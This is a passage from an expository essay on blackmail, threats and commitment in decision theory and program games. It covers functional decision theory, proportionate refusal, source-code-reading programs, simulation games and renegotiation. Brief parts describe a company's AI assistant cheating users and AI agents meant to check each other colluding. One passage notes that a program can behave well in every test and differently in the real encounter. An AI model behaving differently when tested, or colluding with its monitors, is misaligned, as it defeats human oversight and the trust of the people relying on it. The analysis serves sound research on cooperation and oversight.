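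One reader of Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that if the blackmailer is infallible, Fiona can never receive the letter, so the case in which she does badly is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had a fallible blackmailer in mind. Another reader pointed out in 2022 that Fiona would pay $1 if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but replied that she would still refuse to pay some very reliable blackmailers. If ruin costs $1 million, she would refuse to pay any blackmailer who wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

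A bolder reply, which a reader passed on from another forum, is that someone who would refuse should doubt whether she is real. The argument is that a refuser almost always faces this decision only in the blackmailer's imagination, as the blackmailer works out whether to write. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The reader's argument would have some force if the blackmailer ran a complete simulation of the target, including her thoughts, but little if the blackmailer relied on a rough judgement of her character.

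### How to measure success

Schwarz also questions whether Fiona does better than Carl at all. The table covers 10,000 targets of each kind who encounter the blackmailer whose error rate is 0.09%.

| | Carl's policy (pay) | Fiona's policy (refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 10,000 | 9 |
| Average loss per target | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss per letter received | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

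Yudkowsky and Soares compare the losses per target. Schwarz would rather compare how agents do once they face a given decision, however they came to face it, and by that measure Carl does a thousand times better. Schwarz accepts that the comparison per target makes sense for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider which situations its character would get it into. But he doesn't think this shows that refusing to pay is rational. He adds that even the engineer should avoid building a Fiona if someone nearby punishes agents for using functional decision theory.

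Yudkowsky and Soares would call that neighbourhood unfair. Anyone can invent a problem that punishes users of a particular theory, and no theory can do well on all such problems. They claim that Fiona does at least as well as her rivals on fair problems, and they had not managed to construct one where she does worse.

But they could not define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends on how someone acts, not on which theory they follow, yet Fiona always loses and Carl may win. They consider the game unfair to Fiona and would prefer to test Carl against a copy of Carl, but they have no general method for translating problems this way.

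Schwarz thinks the definition favours Fiona. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Similarly, how badly a misjudged refuser does depends on the blackmailer's mistake, which she can't undo. Whether Mechanical Blackmail is a fair test therefore depends on whether the prediction counts as part of the target's behaviour, which the two theories disagree about.

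Schwarz also offers a case in which Fiona's theory seems to do badly without anyone setting out to punish it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory's answer were "no children", the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. He therefore has children and is miserable, while Carl in his place would have none and be happier. A commenter objected in 2022 that the two men don't face the same problem, since only the functional decision theorist's existence depends on the answer. The example still shows that Fiona's reasoning extends well beyond her own reputation, because she considers what would follow if her procedure gave a certain answer for everyone who uses it.

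### Pride as a substitute

A target can also get Fiona's protection without following her decision theory. In another of Schwarz's examples, Stormy is thinking of blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. Exposing her attempt would hurt them both, and it would hurt Donald more than paying. An ordinary Donald pays, so Stormy blackmails him. But if Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than submit, he should refuse according to causal decision theory. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone.

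In the running example, the target's pride would have to make submission feel at least 30 units worse. In Mechanical Blackmail, the pride would have to be worth at least $999,000. MacIntosh's threatener acquired a desire to punish refusals, and a proud target has the corresponding desire not to give in. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

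The fairness standard supports Schwarz on this point. If the blackmailer responds only to what a target would do, she treats a proud Carl exactly as she treats Fiona. A commenter replied that adding pride makes it harder to separate what an agent wants from how it pursues it, and leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. This objection matters for finding the correct theory, but not much for avoiding blackmail.

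Fiona, however, pays if the blackmailer's error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.11%, while a Carl whose pride is worth $2 million refuses at any error rate. He refuses and loses $1 million even if the blackmailer writes to everyone without making predictions. Pride would work as well as Fiona's calculation only if it faded when the blackmailer ignores whether its victims are proud.

### Threateners who do not act on a prediction

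Refusing deters only threateners who predict the refusal and act on that prediction. Suppose a share u of threateners threaten everybody and punish every refusal, while the rest predict perfectly and threaten only those who would pay. In the running example, a target who always pays loses 10 units per encounter, and one who always refuses loses 40 × u on average. Refusing is the better policy only if u is below 0.25. In Mechanical Blackmail, u would have to be below 0.001, or one blackmailer in a thousand.

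If Fiona can tell the two kinds apart, she will refuse those who predict and pay those who don't. But that gives threateners a reason to stop predicting, or at least to seem to have stopped. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay discussed below, argued that targets and threateners are in the same position here. Either side can adopt a fixed policy, of refusing or of threatening, no matter what the other does, and each would like the other to adapt, as in a commitment race. The commenter thought that cooperation among targets, for example, might give them an advantage, but that other factors might favor threateners.

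Fiona's theory could also make her a dangerous threatener. Suppose she makes the demand and Carl, the target, can predict whether she would punish a refusal. He pays her 10 units if her decision procedure outputs "punish", and refuses if it outputs "hold back", leaving her with nothing. The reasoning that led her to refuse blackmail would also lead her to punish a refusal, even at a loss of 5 units, and Carl pays because he can predict this. Functional decision theory therefore lets her sincerely make some threats that Carl, who is forward-looking, could only make as bluffs.

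The answer also depends on how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers predictors who sort people into categories and predict each person's choice from what earlier members of the same category chose. Functional decision theory applies most clearly to a predictor who simulates your thoughts, and its advice is less clear for one who uses categories. A predictor who uses categories doesn't model your decision procedure, but the earlier people also used some procedure, and if you imagine yours giving a different answer, perhaps you should imagine that theirs did too.

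Real-world blackmailers probably predict whether a target will pay from the group it belongs to more than by simulating the target. If a blackmailer writes to every dentist in town because dentists have usually paid, one dentist's private resolve not to pay won't prevent the letter. That resolve would help only if the other dentists reasoned the same way and the blackmailer had noticed.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes a related point with a diagram of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's decision theory is one cause of the prediction. Some predictors use only facts like age, sex and education. Others might also measure eye movements, body language or brain activity, which the agent's way of deciding could affect. If it does, the prediction may stay accurate even after someone changes how the agent decides. A target facing such a predictor has an ordinary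 causal reason to become a refuser before the measurement. Refusing after the measurement can't affect it, so Carl still has no reason to refuse a letter that has already come.

Schwarz argues that this dependence raises a deeper problem, because Fiona has to ask what would be different if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. This is like asking what else would change if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. He knows of no good account of how to answer such questions, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a method for working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem hardly matters if the blackmailer has an exact copy of Fiona, but nobody has a rule for deciding how much the answer from a rough sketch of her would change along with her own. The calculation for Mechanical Blackmail doesn't address this question because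 its error rate is stipulated.

### Proportionate refusal

A target can also pay some of the time, as Ann did in response to Bob's demand in the discussion of commitment races. She followed a rule Yudkowsky suggested for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing.

*Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on the problem, explains that Carl and Eve would both accept $1 because it is better than nothing. A responder whose policy is visible to a proposer like Carl can do much better by rejecting anything below $9, since Carl will then offer $9. But if both players can adopt such policies, each may hold out for $9, and neither has an obvious way to commit first.

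Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts any offer it considers fair, and accepts worse offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the fair share is $5, the limits on how often it accepts worse offers are as follows.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just below | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
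| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

The proposer averages slightly less than $5 in every row, so it might as well offer $5. The rule wastes some money, because both players get nothing when the responder refuses. Yudkowsky accepted the waste because Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid all waste and give players no reason to lie about what they want. *Ultimatum Game* presents the rule as an informal suggestion, and nobody had derived it from a formal version of any decision theory.

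Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats, where the natural baseline is what the threatener would have had without making a threat. In the running example, a sincere threatener who is paid with probability q averages 10q − 5(1 − q), which is below zero only when q is under the one-third limit mentioned earlier. More generally, q has to be below what the threatener loses by punishing, divided by the sum of that loss and the payment it demands.

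A target can therefore pay more often when the punishment is more costly to the threatener. In Mechanical Blackmail, the limit on how often the target can pay without making blackmail profitable is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. A target who pays exactly 99.9% of the time leaves the blackmailer $1 worse off on average. If a letter comes anyway, the target loses $1,999 on average, whereas Fiona would lose $1 million. This greatly weakens Schwarz's objection, since a target who receives the letter will nearly always pay.

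The rule also protects better against threateners who ignore predictions. In the running example, it loses 30 units per threat on average, while strict refusal loses 40. It therefore beats always paying as long as fewer than one in three threateners ignore predictions, compared with one in four for strict refusal. In Mechanical Blackmail, the limit rises from one in a thousand under strict refusal to about one in two under the rule.

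These figures hold only if the blackmailer can tell a target who pays 99.9% of the time from one who always pays, because the first is worthless to her and the second is worth $1,000. If she can't, she will write to both. The target must also randomise in a way she can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a truly random coin from a pseudorandom source, which a perfect predictor could predict. If the blackmailer could predict the result, she would write only when it was going to be "pay", and would collect $1,000 every time.

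Bluffers are a more serious problem. A sincere threatener loses 5 units whenever the target refuses, but a bluffer loses nothing, so it profits from any q above 0. If the target in the running example pays one time in three, a bluffer averages about 3.3 units per threat. The rule therefore works only if the target can detect bluffs and always refuses them. A target who mistakes one bluff in ten for a sincere threat still gives each bluffer an average of 0.33 units, which is enough to attract more bluffers unless they lose something by making a threat. So proportionate refusal requires the threatener to see how often the target would pay, and the target to see whether the threatener would punish a refusal.

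### Boulders, mortgages and second offers

Samin's readers raised several hard cases for the rule. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should swerve, since the boulder won't respond to any policy. But if drivers always swerve for boulders, people who want the road to themselves have a reason to make themselves just as unresponsive. Samin's answer is to swerve for natural boulders but treat a boulder as a threat if somebody set it rolling to make drivers swerve. Another commenter suggested that the real opponent is whoever sent the boulder and stands to benefit. Companies may already use this tactic when they give customer service staff no authority to negotiate.

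The same test separates threats from warnings. One commenter observed that people who ignore "threats" will have a bad time if they count "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" as one. A bank that repossesses a house is serving its own interests, so it is giving a warning, and Samin agreed that the rule does not apply. But he still counted it as a threat if someone had acquired an interest in doing harm in order to extract payments. By his test, MacIntosh's threatener is therefore making a threat, although by Schelling's definition it is only giving a warning. To apply Samin's test, a target needs to know how the threatener came to have its present desires, and it may not be able to learn this by reading those desires.

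Repeated offers can also defeat the rule. Suppose a proposer first asks to keep $9 out of $10, and the responder accepts about half the time. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers an even split, which the responder accepts as fair. On average, the proposer gets about $7 and the responder about $3. Samin suggested always rejecting the first offer from someone who bargains like this, explaining the rule to them, and applying it only to their final offer. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, for example because their alternative turned out worse than they expected. The commenter who raised this saw no way to accept honest second offers without also rewarding tactical ones. A blackmailer who can lower the demand after a refusal, before doing any harm, could exploit the rule in the same way.

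Moderate disagreements about fairness waste little money under the rule, but one reader warned that the rule could be almost as destructive as never giving in when disputes are complicated and the parties might start much further apart. Responders could reduce the damage by revising their idea of fairness whenever others rejected it, but then a proposer could profit by rejecting it on purpose. Samin thinks an adult dealing with strangers should not revise their standard.

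## Programs that read each other's code

The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail has no second decision to make, because a program carries out the threat for her. Suppose the target also lets a program choose for it, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Each program can then read the other's intention exactly, because the code is the intention, and nobody can reconsider after a refusal.

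### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz set out the standard model in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program to play an ordinary game for them, and each program receives the others' code before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs. The model relies on John von Neumann's idea that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to run and as a file to read.

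Tennenholtz's first example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the ordinary game, both players defect and get 0. Now suppose both players submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, because the texts no longer match and the other player's program defects. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this program CliqueBot.

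Tennenholtz then proved a much more general result. Each player has a lowest payoff that the others can hold them to if they set out to harm that player. Some program equilibrium produces any outcome that gives every player at least this payoff, provided the players could produce that outcome in the ordinary game, including by choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In the proof, every player submits the same program, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. The programs follow the plan if all their texts match, and if one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it.

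Some of these equilibria are very uneven. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold the other to a payoff of 0. One player might therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5, respectively. The first player cannot gain by switching programs, because any other program would earn at most 0.

### Extortion and refusal as programs

A threat written into code is sincere because the program will follow its instruction to punish a refusal, even though its owner loses 5 units as a result in the running example. A bluff is visible to anyone who reads the code, because a bluffing program must contain an instruction to accept the refusal.

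Here are three programs for the threatener, all of which demand 10 units, and two for the target.

```
Threatener's programs
  EXTORT:    punish any refusal
  BLUFF:     accept any refusal
  CAUTIOUS:  if the target's program is REFUSE, accept the refusal
             otherwise, punish any refusal

Target's programs
  REFUSE:    refuse
  CHECK:     run the threatener's program to see how it treats a refusal
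             if it would punish, pay
             otherwise, refuse
```

The table shows which pairs are program equilibria.

| Threatener | Target | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTORT | CHECK | −10 | +10 | Yes |
| EXTORT | REFUSE | −40 | −5 | No, either owner would gain by switching |
| BLUFF | CHECK | 0 | 0 | No, the threatener would switch to EXTORT |
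| BLUFF | REFUSE | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| CAUTIOUS | CHECK | −10 | +10 | No, the target would switch to REFUSE |
| CAUTIOUS | REFUSE | 0 | 0 | Yes |

CAUTIOUS collects the same payments from CHECK as EXTORT does and never takes a loss on a pointless punishment, but it can't sustain extortion because it gives the target's owner a reason to submit REFUSE. EXTORT can sustain it because it ignores the target's code. REFUSE likewise protects its owner by ignoring the threatener's code, while CHECK, the only program here that reads a threat and responds sensibly to it, pays the threatener.

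If a target's owner doesn't know whether the target will face EXTORT or CAUTIOUS, the limit for threateners who ignore predictions applies again. REFUSE is then a better choice than CHECK only if fewer than one in four threateners run EXTORT and the rest run CAUTIOUS.

The equilibria also include compromises, in which the average payment can be anything between 0 and 10 units. This follows from Tennenholtz's theorem, because the target can do no better than pay and get −10 if the threatener will punish refusals, and the threatener can get no more than 0 if the target refuses. For example, the target's program could pay half the time when it recognises a particular threatener's program and refuse otherwise. The threatener's program could accept refusals from that target's program and punish refusals from any other. The threatener then averages 5 and would get at most 0 by switching programs.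 The target loses 5 on average and would lose at least 10 by switching. If the target could hand over any amount and the threatener could punish at any time, even payments of 40 units would be possible in equilibrium.

So exact reading removes bluffs but doesn't determine who gives in. The definition of program equilibrium doesn't favour any of these outcomes over the others, and two owners who each expect to get their way may submit EXTORT and REFUSE.

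### Cooperation by proof

Comparing source code is a poor way to recognise a friendly program, because an extra space in one copy of CliqueBot would make both copies defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, called this kind of test fragile and proposed that programs reason about each other's behaviour instead.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, worked out what such programs would do. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every proof up to a certain length. If it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit DUPOC by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

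Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. This outcome is harder to see because the first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second finds a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

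The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can show that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can verify this much by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so the programs find it and cooperate. (Critch's contribution was a version of the theorem for searches of limited length.)

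The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Critch and colleagues describe the argument in four steps:

1. Construct the sentence, which a standard theorem in logic makes possible.
2. Show that if the programs could verify the sentence, they could also verify that they will both cooperate.
3. Since verifying cooperation makes them cooperate, the sentence is true.
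4. Steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of the sentence, so the programs can verify it, and they cooperate.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", seems friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. But a proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and both defect. Critch and his co-authors warn that if two institutions have been cooperating only because neither could be sure that the other would defect, opening their books to each other may end their cooperation.

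Programs that make and receive threats can fall into the same pattern. Suppose the threatener's program plans to punish refusals only if it finds a proof that the target will pay, and the target's program pays only if it finds a proof that a refusal would be punished. A proof that "the threatener plans to punish and the target pays" would make that statement true, so with long enough searches the target pays, even though both programs look restrained. Suppose instead that the defaults are reversed, so the threatener accepts refusals only if it can prove that the target will refuse, and the target refuses only if it can prove that the threatener will accept. The threatener now looks aggressive and the target timid, but by the same argument the target refuses and is not punished.

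Neither of these pairs is an equilibrium. In the first, the target's owner would do better with REFUSE, and in the second, the threatener's owner would do better with EXTORT. Proofs let programs recognise each other's plans even when their code is written differently, but a program that ignores the other side still has an advantage.

Searching through proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Programs could save most of that time by trying the most likely proofs first, or they could run each other's code instead of searching for proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. If the probability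 is 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average, and the cooperation then passes back up the chain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind treat any two opponents the same if they act the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had language models read and write the programs.

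### Paying to simulate the other player

In program games, every player reads the others' code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies simulation games, which add an option to an ordinary game. One player, the simulator, can pay a fee to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then choose the best response. The other player doesn't know whether the simulator has looked.

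In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage it. If the company plays fair, she and the company split a $50,000 profit, but if it cheats, it takes all $150,000. If she can't simulate the assistant, Alice expects to be cheated and declines. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it would do.

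This creates a new equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it. Simulating costs her $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the company was going to cheat, so at a cheating rate of 7% the average saving equals the fee. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If the fee fell to $3,500, the company would cheat half as often, but Alice would simulate just as often, because she only has to simulate often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

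Kovařík and his co-authors proved that simulation can make both players better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player, provided the payoff deducted for simulating is small enough. But if one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Having the option to simulate can also leave the simulator worse off, as in this game, where the simulator chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

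| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for that player in both rows, and the simulator answers with Down and gets 2. If the simulator is going to simulate, the other player can choose Right instead. The simulator's best response is then Up, so its payoff falls to 1 while the other player's rises from 1 to 2. The simulator can be worse off in this way even if simulation is free and optional.

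Kovařík and his co-authors discuss threats only briefly, along with Chicken. In such games, each player usually has an equilibrium that favours them. They point out that if someone pays the simulator to simulate the other player, so that it always does, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears.

In the running example, suppose the target is the simulator. If it always looks, the threatener plans to punish refusals, and the target sees this and pays. If it looks only some of the time and otherwise refuses without looking, a threatener who plans to punish gains 10 when the target looks and loses 5 when it doesn't, so the plan is profitable only if the target looks more than a third of the time. If the threatener is the simulator and always looks, the target refuses, and the threatener sees the refusal and does not punish it.

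The last case depends on the assumption that once the simulator knows what the other player will do, it always chooses its best response, and so never carries out a non-credible threat. A threatener who simulates must therefore behave like CAUTIOUS rather than EXTORT, and a target who simulates must behave like CHECK rather than REFUSE. Kovařík and colleagues, who make this assumption, acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply. The limit is severe for blackmail, because the assumption excludes the two programs that gain by being unresponsive.

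They also assume that simulating a player reveals the result of any random choice that player makes, so proportionate refusal would not protect a target from such a simulator. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players who can randomise in a way the simulator cannot predict.

### Revealing intentions without revealing weaknesses

Simulation can harm both players if it reveals more than intentions. In another example from Kovařík and his co-authors, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100 units. One would then choose a four-letter password to protect their profits. If the other person can learn the password by simulating that choice, that person will steal the money, so the two never start the business.

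A target has a similar problem. If it opens its code to prove that it would refuse to pay, the threatener may also learn what would hurt the target most and use that to make a more effective threat.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied this problem through an example about war. One country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if the second country rejects the offer. The first country doesn't know how strong the second one is. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, that fighting costs each side 0.1, and that the second country would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. The second country would then accept no less than 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. If the first country thinks there is an 80% chance that the second is weak, it does best to offer 0.2, and it ends up at war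 with a strong opponent one time in five.

A strong country would like to show its strength and receive 0.6 without a fight. But inspectors assessing its army would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would not launch a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the place, it would attack. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war they could have avoided.

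DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reads the other's device and reveals private information only if the other device is bound to reveal its own information and carry out the agreed plan. In the example, the strong country would let the inspectors in only if the first country had bound itself to offer 0.6 and not attack. If one side submits a different device, the other side punishes it and reveals nothing.

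They proved that these devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as they would expect if the others punished them, including every such outcome that wastes nothing. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, the result also covers very uneven outcomes, because the harsher the punishment for leaving an agreement, the worse its terms can be. Conditional disclosure can therefore prevent a war that neither side wants and still leave the weaker party with less than a fair share.

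DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does this without requiring an exact copy of itself. It extends Oesterheld's method, so it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

Such programs would raise two practical problems. First, the owner has to show that the published code is the code that will run. Otherwise, a bluffer could publish EXTORT and run BLUFF, and a target could publish REFUSE and run CHECK. Second, publishing the code may expose the private information the program was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module from the secrets. They also suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they could inspect each other fully but report only what the devices had agreed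 to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### Partial transparency

A program that can see only part of the other's code, or only how it behaves in tests, has to work with probabilities. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program a belief about its opponent, with a probability for each program the opponent might be. The game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs shown earlier, so these experiments contain no blackmail. The researchers were interested in AI agents that are supposed to check on each other, for whom cooperation would mean collusion.

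They used a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The results depended on two settings, transparency and caution. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program's belief contained no information about which program its opponent was, to 1, where the belief identified the opponent exactly. Caution was how sure a program had to be that it was facing one of the opponents with which it would cooperate before it cooperated. At a caution of 0.8, for example, it had to be at least 80% sure.

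They worked out the equilibria for each combination and simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for beliefs based on how similarly programs behaved and for beliefs based on how similar their code was.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
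|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended there. DUPOC was the only program that both players used at least some of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

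The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the experimenters settled a few matches that depend on an open question about proof length. When those matches were settled the opposite way, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and his co-authors also proved that DUPOC always defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, which solved one of the problems that Critch and his co-authors had left open. A computer has checked the proof.

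For threats, the theorem about undetectable deviations is more useful than the thresholds. Suppose each player can change what their program does without changing what the other side sees. Then, leaving aside randomised choices of program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, however much else the players can see. Thousands of facts about a program don't help the other side if none of them would change when its owner altered the important line. Tests are a common example. If a program can tell a test from the real encounter, its owner can make it behave well in every test and behave differently in the real encounter.

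In the running example, the compromise in which the target pays half the time would no longer be an equilibrium, because the target's owner could secretly stop paying and the threatener's program would go on accepting the refusals. The two ordinary equilibria, full payment and no payment, would remain.

In the experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, but it could also lead to more successful threats. In the running example, the critical risk of 0.25 plays a similar role to caution. If 20 in 100 threateners are sincere, a target who can't read them refuses everyone. But if the target reads both sincere and insincere threateners correctly more than about 57% of the time, a reading of "sincere" raises its estimate that the threat is sincere above 0.25, and it pays. Reading threateners only slightly better than chance can therefore be enough to make sincere threats work.

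### Renegotiating a clash

Even with perfect transparency, EXTORT can still meet REFUSE, because each owner chooses a program before seeing the other's and may expect the other side to give way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) looked for a way to make such clashes less destructive.

In one example of the problem, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Each person gets 3 from their own favourite slot and 1 from the other person's. A third slot gives each of them 1, and if the assistants don't agree, both get 0. If each person expects the other's assistant to yield to a fixed demand, both will submit "always my slot", and there will be no meeting.

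A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default, together with a list of replacements for bad outcomes. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults ran.
3. If both programs list the same replacement for that outcome, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise, it plays its part in the default outcome.

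Every replacement has to be at least as good for both sides as the outcome it replaces. In the meeting example, both assistants could replace "no meeting" with the third slot. Two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, giving each country a chance equal to its chance of winning the war.

A change of this kind is called a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves nobody worse off, whichever default programs the players started with, and in at least one case it leaves someone better off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to whole games, where one game can be a safe improvement on another even if nobody knows which equilibrium the players would reach in either. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. A surrogate goal, which diverts threats towards something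 the agent's owner doesn't care about, is also meant to make a failed threat less harmful without changing who gives way.

The players still have to agree on the replacement, and each will prefer a different one. In the running example, EXTORT and REFUSE produce −40 for the target and −5 for the threatener. Both would be better off if the target paid or if the threatener gave up. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without harming the other. They showed that each player loses nothing by accepting replacements that give both sides at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes.

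The efficient outcomes in the running example run from full payment to no payment, so the worst of them gives the target −10 and the threatener 0. The target can safely accept any replacement that leaves it at −10 or better and the threatener at exactly 0. The threatener can safely accept any that leaves the target at exactly −10 and itself at 0 or better. The two sets overlap at a single point, which a lottery can reach:

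| Result of the lottery | Probability | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener accepts the refusal | 6/9 | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | 1/9 | −10 | +10 |
| The threatener punishes | 2/9 | −40 | −5 |
| Average | | −10 | 0 |

The target does no better than if it had paid at once, and the threatener does no better than if it had never made a threat, but they avoid most of the damage.

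The result assumes that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. Each player must be certain that the other's program won't treat a renegotiating program worse than that program's default. Under this assumption, neither side is worse off than before if the programs don't agree on a replacement. The assumption seems reasonable for the meeting, where neither side has an obvious reason to object to the third slot.

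The theorem is less reassuring for a target of threats, because it holds each player's beliefs about the other's program fixed, and the prospect of renegotiation may change which programs people submit. Without renegotiation, EXTORT is profitable only if fewer than two in three targets refuse. With the lottery, it loses nothing on average when a target refuses, so it is profitable if anyone pays. A threatener who would have left a known refuser alone no longer has a reason to do so, and if the threat is made, that target's payoff falls from 0 to −10.

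A target could keep some deterrence by accepting only replacements that leave the threatener with a small loss, such as 1 unit, which it would still prefer to losing 5. But the threatener might hold out for the lottery. If neither program gave way, both would fall back on their defaults, and the threatener would punish the refusal.

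## Studies of people whose intentions could be read

Faces, brain activity and telegrams sometimes reveal what people would do, even though people have no source code to publish. Some studies of such leaks are about threats, and test whether others can tell who would carry out a costly punishment. Other studies are about reservation prices, meaning the worst deal that someone would accept. A negotiator can learn a reservation price without finding out whether anyone would carry out a threat.

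### Anger as a commitment

An angry person may punish a refusal even though it hurts both sides, without a forfeit or a machine to compel them. The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that this makes anger useful. People think twice before taking advantage of someone they expect to be furious, so a hot temper can benefit a person even though each outburst hurts them. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the idea to Schelling's work on commitment, which explains why a house seller who throws a tantrum at a low offer might get a better price than a calm one. Frank also applied the idea to love, sympathy and jealousy, and proposed that natural selection had shaped such emotions to work as commitments. His angry person resembles Schwarz's proud target, whom a blackmailer leaves alone.

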